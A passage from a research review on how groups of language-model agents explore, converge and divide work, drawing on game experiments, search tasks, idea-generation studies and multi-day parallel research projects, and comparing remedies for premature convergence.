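The discovery game is the most relevant to exploration. The safe option yields 10. The unknown option yields a net 16 (24 minus a cost of 8), but no agent knows this at the start. Ilami and Heydari do not report how often agents chose the unknown option, but the welfare figures allow an estimate. Ten agents that always played safe would reach a welfare of 1,283, and ten that always chose the unknown option would reach 2,053. The averages therefore imply that agents chose the unknown option about 70 percent of the time without links and 97 percent with all of them.

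Most of these choices were not exploration, because the option was no longer new to the group once one agent had tried it. Even without links, the summary gave all agents the best reward found so far, so the links did not spread the discovery. They only let agents see others choosing the same option, which seems to have been enough to get most of the agents that were still playing safe to choose it too.

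The game also gives agents little opportunity to free ride. In the one-explorer game from the theory section, everyone benefits from a single exploration, whereas here each agent must give up 8 every time it uses the discovery. The group does best when all ten agents make the same choice, so convergence helps. With only one unknown option, seeing others cannot narrow the group's search as it did among the 25 options in Jha and colleagues' experiment.

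Ilami and Heydari do not report which agents explored or whether the same agents kept exploring. They logged every choice, so one could determine both from the data.

In the public goods game, an agent loses half a token for each token it contributes, but the group gains a net 4 tokens. By the same kind of estimate, agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens when there were no links between them and fewer than 6 when all were linked. Seeing what others contributed mainly caused low contributions to spread.

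The crowded bar game shows how badly identical agents can do when they need to behave differently. Each visitor gains 10 if the bar is uncrowded and loses 2 if it is crowded, while each agent that stays home gains 1. The group does best when six agents go, for a total of 64 per round. The group averaged about 15 per round without links and just under 10 with all of them, slightly less than the 10 it would have gained if every agent had stayed home. Ten agents that each tossed a coin would have averaged a total of about 40. The prompt probably lowered the agents' totals by telling all ten that the bar was usually the better choice.

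Ilami and Heydari also compared four ways of arranging 40 links. In the three games where links reduced welfare, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. Welfare under it was 13 to 33 percent lower than under the best arrangement. In the discovery game, the arrangement changed welfare by less than 2 percent.

These results all come from one small model, and Ilami and Heydari adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could make a difference. They also did not compare individual with shared rewards.

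### Copies that act alike when it pays to differ

Agents in the crowded bar had a selfish reason to act differently from one another, but they failed to do so. Chong, Khor and Ismady studied a similar problem, the minority game, in *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026). In this game, an odd number of agents choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. They mixed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a weaker one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in groups of 11.

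A stronger model can win more often if the weaker ones are predictable. Suppose each weak agent picks side A with probability 0.6, and each strong agent detects this and picks side B with probability 0.8. On average, each weak agent then adds 0.2 votes to A's lead, and each strong agent takes 0.6 votes away from it. In a large group, B stays the minority side and the strong agents tend to win as long as they make up less than a quarter of the group. Above that share, they make B the majority side and tend to lose.

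They could avoid this by dividing themselves between the sides. In the experiment, a single strong agent had a small and uncertain advantage. Two or three strong agents had none, and six did worse than the weak agents. Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number to vary its choices with. In theory, this could have restored the advantage, but the agents based few of their choices on the number, and the advantage did not return. The study is a small pilot with one pair of models.

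*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes similarity that models show by default from similarity that arises in response to incentives. According to Chong and colleagues, its experiment paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself. When the game rewarded the two for choosing differently, they still made the same choice 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for pairs of people. The copies were probably alike from the start. They cannot have drifted toward a common strategy because it was profitable, since the common strategy lost money.

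Reinforcement learning may handle coordination problems like the bar game better than prompting does. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work predicting that reinforcement learners in this game will split into those who always go and those who never do. In the paper's own experiments, language-model agents coordinated no better than simple baselines.

### Sixteen agents on one map

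*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated Mason and Watts's search experiment with language models. Groups of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b searched a 101-by-101 grid for 15 rounds. Each cell had a hidden payoff of up to 100. Each agent had one objective, to maximize its own total payoff, and could see everything that three neighbors had tried and earned.

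Almost all agents chose the exact center of the grid in the first round (7,677 of 7,680 choices). No agent had seen another's choice yet, so they were not copying each other. The reward rule did not favor the center either. An agent that started there along with all its neighbors learned nothing from them, so even a purely selfish agent would have done better to start elsewhere.

He and colleagues then added one sentence to the first-round prompt, telling agents to pick their first cell at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points. By comparison, the choice among Mason and Watts's eight networks made a difference of less than 3 points.

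They also ran two standard search algorithms on the same maps with the same information. These algorithms use the observations so far to estimate each cell's payoff and the uncertainty of that estimate, and they favor cells with a high estimate or high uncertainty. The table gives ranges across three difficulty levels.

| Searchers | Average payoff in the last round | Games in which the group found a payoff of 99 or more |
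|---|---|---|
| Language models, default | 84–91 | 25–54% |
| Language models, random start | 93–97 | 62–76% |
| Search algorithms | 97–100 | 91–99% |

The groups using search algorithms also converged. By the last round, the average distance between two agents had fallen to 2 or 3 cells for both the algorithms and the language models, compared with about 10 cells for the people in Mason and Watts's original experiment. Unlike the language models, the algorithms had usually found the highest peak by then. Agents lose little by gathering in one place once the search is over, so a measure of diversity at the end of an experiment cannot show whether they gathered too early.

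He and colleagues counted an agent as copying if it chose a cell within 3 cells of a neighbor's last choice. The copying rate was 77 percent for the default language models, 86 percent for those with a random start, about 75 percent for the algorithms and 54 percent for people. These rates probably overstate imitation, since an agent that repeats its own choice also counts as copying if a neighbor's last choice was nearby.

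The correlation between how much agents copied and how much they earned is more informative. It was about 0.9 for the algorithms, 0.69 for people and only 0.25 for the default language models. The models seem to have followed their neighbors without giving enough weight to how well those neighbors were doing.

Shorter paths between agents helped the algorithms and the language models with a random start, as they had helped people, but made no clear difference to the default models. Map complexity did not change this, which goes against Lazer and Friedman's prediction. But the comparison with people is loose, because the people searched different maps.

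### Settling on one peer too early

An agent can also explore too little when no other agent is available to explore for it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers for 50 rounds. One peer answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. In every round, the model saw how often it had asked each peer and how often the answer had been right. The prompt also included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try.

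Choi and colleagues ran the task 30 times with each of Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three models tended to commit to one peer within the first few rounds and then use it almost exclusively. In many runs they chose the worse peer. They also tended to settle on one peer when both were equally good. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models.

A standard algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound, avoids this trap by giving each peer the score

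success rate + √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the model has asked that peer. Suppose that after ten rounds, peer A has answered six of nine questions correctly and peer B has failed its only one. A's score is 0.67 + 0.51 = 1.17, and B's is 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the algorithm gives B another chance. A model that looks only at success rates may never ask B again.

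In a further test, one peer was right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Qwen2.5 7B ended up relying on the worse peer in half of the runs. This fell to 23 percent of runs when the prompt included the formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the finished scores. The model seems to have been able to follow an exploration rule but not to do the calculation reliably itself.

The models could not free ride in this task, because only their own choices produced information about the two peers. So if a group of such agents stops exploring early, that is weak evidence of free riding.

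Choi and colleagues also studied groups in which every agent chose whom to consult. In one group, GPT-5 worked with three weaker models on difficult science questions and consulted the same one, Qwen2.5 7B, in 294 of 297 interactions. In another, ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B each held a different document, only some of which helped answer the question. Agents prompted to balance exploring and exploiting did worse there than agents that picked a peer at random. An algorithm that added a bonus for uncertainty, much like UCB, did substantially better than both.

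### A common goal without lasting roles

If individual rewards were the main obstacle to taking different roles, agents with a common goal should find it easier to do so. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, tested groups of 2 to 17 players in a number-guessing game similar to Ilami and Heydari's. The group succeeds when its players' numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, every player learns whether the sum was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

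Suppose three players' numbers add up to 15 less than the target. If each player adds 15, the group overshoots by 30. The easiest solution is for one player to add 15 while the other two keep their numbers the same. Some people learn to keep their number unchanged. In games where players learned the size of the error, 4 percent of people in small groups kept the same number throughout, compared with 12 percent in medium-sized groups and 19 percent in large ones. Maini and colleagues tested several language models with two styles of prompt, and none of the agents kept the same number throughout.

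On average, groups of people corrected about 77 percent of the error in the next round, while groups of models corrected about 139 percent and so tended to overshoot. People also improved more reliably from one game to the next.

Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train another model, Qwen2.5 14B, to keep its number more often. This worked, but the training rewarded the agent directly for keeping its number. The result therefore does not show whether the model would have discovered this role from a reward for the group's success.

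These players adjust their numbers but do not explore in the sense of trying options with unknown payoffs. Still, the result, like that of the tag game in the previous section, suggests that a common goal is not enough to produce a division of labor.

### Variety in groups that generate ideas

Open-ended tasks often have no payoff. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss research topics and write more than 10,000 proposals in total. They measured variety mainly with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set effectively contains. Ten copies of one idea score 1, and ten completely unrelated ideas score 10. Unlike Shannon entropy, the score accounts for how similar the ideas are.

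The roles that Chen and colleagues assigned to the agents strongly affected how varied their proposals were. Groups playing junior researchers scored 8.1 for variety, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.7. Groups with a senior leader also produced little variety. The experts' proposals were somewhat better, averaging 8.5 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.9 for the juniors' proposals.

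Seniority alone does not explain the loss, because senior agents produced more variety than junior ones when all of them talked as equals. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. That explanation fits the groups with a leader better than the groups of experts from different fields, which had no designated leader.

Increasing group size from three to seven agents raised diversity only slightly, from a Vendi score of about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups also converged sooner when more of their agents could talk to each other. Within a single discussion, however, ideas became more varied over time, even while proposals from separate discussions remained similar. From within a group, the agents may therefore appear to be exploring new ideas when other groups are exploring similar ones.

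The agents earned nothing, so the loss of variety cannot be a response to individual reward. It resembles what happened to the undirected team of AI researchers in the first section.

### Mixed groups of people and models

Including people can make a group of agents less uniform. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to guess a hidden word and received a score for how close each guess was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. In most conditions, a different player took over each round and saw the best guess from the previous one. Li and colleagues compared games with only people, games with only Gemini 2.5 Flash, and mixed games in which a person or a model, chosen at random, played each round. The people in mixed games did not know that models were taking part.

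| Players | Average of the best score so far | Share of guesses that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 65.3 | 37% |
| Half Gemini 2.5 Flash, half GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | Not given here |
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 58% |
| One person playing all ten rounds | Lower than in mixed games | 86% |

Mixed groups had more variety than groups of models but less than people working without models, including groups of people who took turns. The mixed groups also had the highest average score, mostly because they improved faster, but groups of people had caught up by the last two rounds.

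In games without people, the models stayed close to the previous best guess in 99 percent of rounds, whether that guess was good or bad. People searched more widely when the guess they received was poor. When models and people played together, the models made more varied guesses and scored higher than they did without people, while people scored about the same as in all-human games.

Combining two models also raised the score. Gemini scored 65.3 and GPT-5.1 scored 64.1, while the two together scored 72.8. Part of the benefit of mixed groups may therefore come simply from differences between players. Li and colleagues did not vary the rewards for individual or group success in any of these conditions.

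People explore and models exploit in some tasks, but not in all. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd et al., 2026) reviews an experiment in which people and models repeatedly rewrote each other's stories. Networks of only models began with the most variety, but mixed networks overtook them after several generations. In the mixed networks, models discarded most of each story they received, while people preserved its characters and plot. Mixed groups kept more variety in both experiments, but people contributed continuity in this one and new directions in the other.

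### The comparison that is still missing

Few experiments give the same language model an individual goal in one condition and a group goal in the other. The closest is *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which gave models either a "Selfish" or a "Collective" prompt in games about public goods, shared resources and avoiding a common loss. Groups did worse as the share of agents with collective prompts fell, especially in large groups playing the common-loss game. When more successful prompts could spread, selfish prompts came to dominate groups of 64. In two of the three games, collective prompts persisted better in groups of four.

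Those games test how much agents give up for others, and none involves searching for something unknown. No published experiment appears to make the same comparison for exploration.

A suitable experiment could give groups of ten copies of a model a problem like the ten-agent example from the first section. Agents in half of the groups would try to maximize their own scores, and agents in the other half would try to maximize their group's total. All agents should see both their own score and the group's total after every round, so that only their goals differ. The two prompts should also avoid words such as "selfish" or "cooperate", which could change behavior regardless of the payoffs.

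Each kind of group would need a version in which agents cannot see each other's results. If individual goals reduce exploration only when results are visible, free riding is a likely explanation. If isolated agents explore just as little, the cause is more likely that the model generally explores little, as in the delegation study. Giving half the groups distinct starting points would show how much of the convergence comes from the agents' initial similarity.

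Researchers would also have to check that the agents respond to payoffs. They could raise the penalty for exploring above one agent's gain from it but keep it below the whole group's gain. As in the one-explorer game, only agents with group goals should keep exploring. If agents with individual goals behave the same way, the stated goal is not working as an incentive, and the experiment cannot test the effect of individual reward.

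To detect a lasting division, the researchers would track which agents explore in each round and test whether the same ones do so more often than chance would predict. Copies with fixed weights can differ only through the text they see and random variation in their answers, so any lasting role must depend on an agent's name or its record of earlier rounds. The researchers could distinguish between these by erasing the records halfway through. If the same agents kept exploring, their names would be the likely reason.

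Even this experiment would test only how models follow a stated goal. To test what they learn from rewards, researchers would have to train separate copies on individual and shared rewards, using the same task and amount of data. Avalon-M1 covers only the shared-reward condition.

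## Language-model agents doing research in parallel

Agents doing research have far more options than players in a controlled game, so they can spread out more. Several groups have let language-model agents work on one open problem for days and recorded what the agents tried. Most of the agents settled on a few approaches early. None of these experiments compared agents rewarded for their own results with agents rewarded for the group's, but they show how much agents can converge for reasons other than this difference in rewards.

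### Nine agents with and without starting directions

The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment, mentioned in the first section, worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The strong model scores 0 if it ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

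Each team consisted of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent ran its own experiments, posted findings on a shared forum and could download the other agents' code. It could submit any number of results to a server that returned their scores. On one team, each agent's prompt suggested a different starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, explains that the directions were deliberately vague. For example, one prompt recommended tools for examining a model's inner workings, and another recommended giving some training examples more weight. After that, the agents decided what to try.

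The team with directions reached 0.97 within five days, after a total of 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The team without them improved more slowly and ended at a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score.

Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, combining several models, or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To track variety, they computed the entropy of the families the agents were working on at each step, which would be 3.17 bits for nine agents in nine different families. Entropy collapsed only in the undirected team, whose agents gathered on a few families such as self-training.

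This evidence comes from one team per condition. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in entropy by resampling individual agents, but agents that read the same forum are not independent. If an early success with self-training led the others to adopt it, a second undirected team might have converged on a different method, or converged more slowly.

Apart from their effect on variety, the directions may have helped because they contained advice from people who knew the field. A third team whose agents all received the complete list would have shown how much the advice alone helped.

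The experiment suggests that a division of exploratory work can last once someone has set it up, because the directed agents were free to copy whichever agent was ahead. But entropy does not show whether each agent kept to its own family or whether agents swapped families. The experiment also does not show that agents can learn to divide the work, because the researchers assigned the directions.

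During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. These ideas clustered around self-training too, even though Claude had no forum findings to copy. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the clustering but did not remove it. Agents that worked from this pool made much less progress, partly because many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice.

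### Four agents choose the same data

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to do well on six kinds of tasks, including mathematics, logic and code. Each agent had eight processors for training and could read the other agents' files and use the models they had trained. In 104 hours, the agents raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version that Qwen's developer had trained to follow instructions.

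Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same collection of reasoning examples, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, as their main training data. It made up 76 to 87 percent of the public data in each agent's first mixture. During the whole project, the agents looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27. None compared AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled with another collection under otherwise equal conditions.

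The agents had instructions to raise the test score as high as possible. Each agent would submit one model at the end, and only the best of the four would count as the team's result. This rule favors spreading out, but it was not in the instructions, and the agents learned of it only at hour 15.8. They had therefore chosen their data without knowing whether they would be judged separately or as a team.

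Learning the rule changed how the agents worked together. Until then, they had read each other's files 37 times but had not written notes for each other or used each other's models. One agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds after the announcement, and the team did so 57 times in all. Averaging the weights of several agents' models raised the best score from 61.7, for a model trained by a single agent, to 65.5.

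However, the agents did not use the rule to take separate risks. By the fourth day, all four were refining variants of the same model, and their final submissions scored within 0.6 points of each other.

One agent did try to add variety. At hour 36, Agent 3 noticed that all of the team's models came from the same collection of examples. It trained a new model, starting from the original Qwen model and using reasoning examples from a different source, in the hope that averages of less similar models would score higher. Ten hours later, the new model had stalled at about 55, while the team's best was near 62. Agent 3 then averaged the new model with an existing one, giving the new model one third of the weight. The logic score fell from 53.8 to 44.6, and Agent 3 gave up on the new model. The team also abandoned another model, trained on shorter examples, because it scored lower.

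The new data may have been worse, but the comparison was also unfavorable to them because the new model was compared with the result of almost two days of work by four agents. The new model scored 55 after ten hours, higher than the 49.7 that Agent 3's first model had reached at a similar stage, although Agent 3 had learned better training methods in the meantime.

Agent 4's notes suggest a further reason. It had found that averaging two equally strong models from different lines of work added about 2.7 points, while averaging a strong model with weaker ones added nothing. By that rule, an alternative doesn't help the team until it has caught up, so an agent that judges it by its current score will drop it too early. If Agent 3 had continued, the team would have lost little more than its help with the main model, since only the best submission counted.

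The team reached a score of 60 within the first day and gained only about seven more points over the next three. Zhou and colleagues consider the small number of different ideas the clearest limit on the agents' work. But they ran the project only once and had no team that started with varied data, so their results don't show how much variety would have added.

### Early choices without anyone to copy

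Zhou and colleagues attribute the choice of data to the agents being four copies of one model, with the same knowledge. Some copying within the first hour is also possible, because the paper reports only the total number of times agents read each other's files, not when they did so.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of agents acting alike when they have the same model, information and tools. In one, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a computer game, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In another, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could communicate, but that did not lead them to choose different projects.

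Identical agents do not always settle on similar solutions, though. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times independently on a programming-contest problem. They had a language model judge which solutions took similar approaches and drew a map from its judgments. The solutions formed five clusters, and most runs stayed in the cluster they had entered early. The runs' best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the low-scoring runs did not catch up even with much more computing time. These score differences do not depend on how the solutions were grouped, although the number of clusters partly does.

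Agents that work alone, with no one to copy or compete with, can commit just as early to a narrow goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents six days each to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach, even though AI reviewers kept criticizing their drafts. The original authors rejected both resulting papers.

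### How similar AI hypotheses and analyses are

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, measured the similarity of hypotheses across models as well as within them. They gave 12 models from four providers the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Each model answered ten times per paper. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed the similarity between lists, with 1 as the maximum.

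Answers from different providers' models were almost as similar to each other as repeated answers from the same model. In materials science, the average similarity was 0.64 between providers' models and 0.72 within the same model. In biology, the averages were 0.69 and 0.76.

Bisht and colleagues also used the Vendi score, described in the previous section, to estimate the effective number of different hypotheses in a set of ten. In materials science, the score was 2.9 for ten answers from one model and 3.6 for one answer from each of ten models. In biology, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

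Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because all hypotheses about a paper had to build on that paper. The experiment also did not include hypotheses written by people, which might resemble each other too. Bisht and colleagues suspect that models converge because developers train them to give answers that human raters prefer, but their experiment does not isolate that cause.

A comparison with people gave a less uniform picture. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) drew on a study in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on this question and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams. No run had access to any other.

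Each statistical model that an agent or a team fitted was recorded as a set of 174 yes-or-no choices, such as whether it included a certain country or controlled for unemployment. The similarity of two models is the number of choices they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If each makes ten choices and they share six, the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43.

| Statistical models compared | Median similarity |
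|---|---|
| Codex with Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code with Codex | 0.55 |
| Claude Code with Claude Code | About 0.45 |
| People with people | About 0.45 |
| Codex with people | 0.45 |
| Claude Code with people | 0.38 |

Codex's statistical models varied much less than those of the human teams, but Claude Code's varied about as much as the human teams' did. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that agents do not necessarily converge on one standard analysis.

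However, the statistical models could vary widely even if the 20 runs took similar directions. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, compared with 16 for the human teams. If every run works through the same long list of variations, two models picked at random will often differ even though the runs are nearly identical.

All 20 Claude Code runs tested the effect of immigration on support for jobs, housing and income policies. All 20 also planned to compare alternative sources of immigration data, which none of the human teams planned to do. Both agents varied the set of countries less than people did. Half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier study, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and the agents rarely included Eastern Europe.

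### Convergence without competition for pay

In these experiments, agents made similar choices when they could not copy each other and had no prize to compete for. Claude's list of ideas clustered around self-training before any agent had posted a finding, and Codex repeated much the same analysis in separate runs. So convergence in a team of individually rewarded agents is not, by itself, evidence that the rewards caused it.

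The experiments do not show that rewards are unimportant either. Individual rewards could make agents abandon their own directions sooner, or a reward for new finds could keep them working in different directions. A case in Anthropic's multi-agent study fits the second possibility. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws. A separate agent accepted a flaw only if it was valid and new to the team. The 45 agents built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of flaws.

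Under that rule, an agent got no credit for finding a flaw that another agent had already reported. Crowding also reduces each searcher's reward when searchers split a prize, but here the first finder got everything. In the weak-to-strong experiment, an agent could earn a high score by slightly improving a popular method. This difference could explain why the first group specialized and the second gathered on a few ideas, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. Anthropic did not run a comparison group in which duplicate finds counted, and it gives no figures on how specialized the agents became.

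### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have tried several ways to keep agents from settling on the same few ideas. The tasks and measures differ between rows of this table, so the results are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different starting direction for each of nine agents | Score from 0 to 1 | A little under 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Five agents share findings and each claims a distinct approach | Games solved | 2.2% | 8.0% |
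| One agent's work periodically splits into four fresh attempts | Normalized score | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Ten models instead of one | Distinct hypotheses among ten | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Assigning directions to agents produced a large improvement in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but someone has to know enough about the problem to choose the directions. The directions should also leave agents some freedom, since Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when a fixed sequence of steps kept them from trying an idea with a quick test before committing to it. Assigned roles don't always help. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, telling them which kinds of teams to form made little difference, and the games were bad with or without those instructions.

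Agents can also choose their own directions if they have a way to avoid duplicates. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), identical agents raced to claim numbered slots, and each then had to declare an approach that differed from those already claimed. This gave them the kind of signal that the searchers in front of two boxes lacked. Agents posted their results in a shared workspace. They were supposed to adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better, and even then to keep one meaningful variation of their own.

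On a set of 25 puzzle games, five such agents solved as many games as 33 independent agents would have. In a separate task, four agents had to minimize the size of a program that recognizes handwritten digits. They got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent. The independent agents neither shared findings nor claimed approaches, so the experiment does not show which of the two made the difference.

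Park and colleagues also found conditions under which independent agents do as well or better. In the puzzle games, independent agents were ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because coordination takes effort before it brings any benefit. On a set of computer tasks where agents could not reliably tell which partial solution was better, two agents that shared did no better than two independent ones.

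These results only partly support limiting communication, which preserved variety in many of the simulations of organizations. Isolating agents prevents copying, but identical agents still make similar choices from the start, and good findings can't spread. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings and got the best performance when every agent had a full local copy of everyone's findings, but they do not report how this affected variety. No study of research agents seems to have varied only how much the agents see of each other.

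Cai and colleagues' remedy limits what an agent sees of its own past. Four agents start from nothing, and the best one continues alone. After one third of the budget has been used, and again after two thirds, four new agents receive copies of the continuing agent's files but not its earlier conversation. Each new agent gets about 6 percent of the budget, and the best one continues. This method had the highest average score on 12 of 13 tasks.

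On the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, a single uninterrupted agent scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation raised this to 0.55, splitting into four attempts without clearing it gave 0.57, and doing both gave 0.71. An agent's record of its own reasoning therefore seems to help keep it near its first idea. The method temporarily restores variety without giving any agent a lasting role.

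Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue on philosophical grounds that breakthroughs will come from diverse teams of agents. Combining different models is an obvious way to reduce similarity, but measurements suggest that adding another company's model may not be enough. Bisht and colleagues found that taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of from one raised the effective number by only about a fifth to a quarter. In the immigration study, whether adding the other company's agent increased diversity would depend on which agent a team started with. Statistical models by Claude Code and Codex were less alike than two by Codex but more alike than two by Claude Code. Statistical models by people differed most from Claude Code's.

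Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team of different models might converge less than their four identical agents did, but they have not tested this. A good test would let mixed and uniform teams work on the same problem for several days, because models that suggest similar ideas at first may still react differently to what they find.
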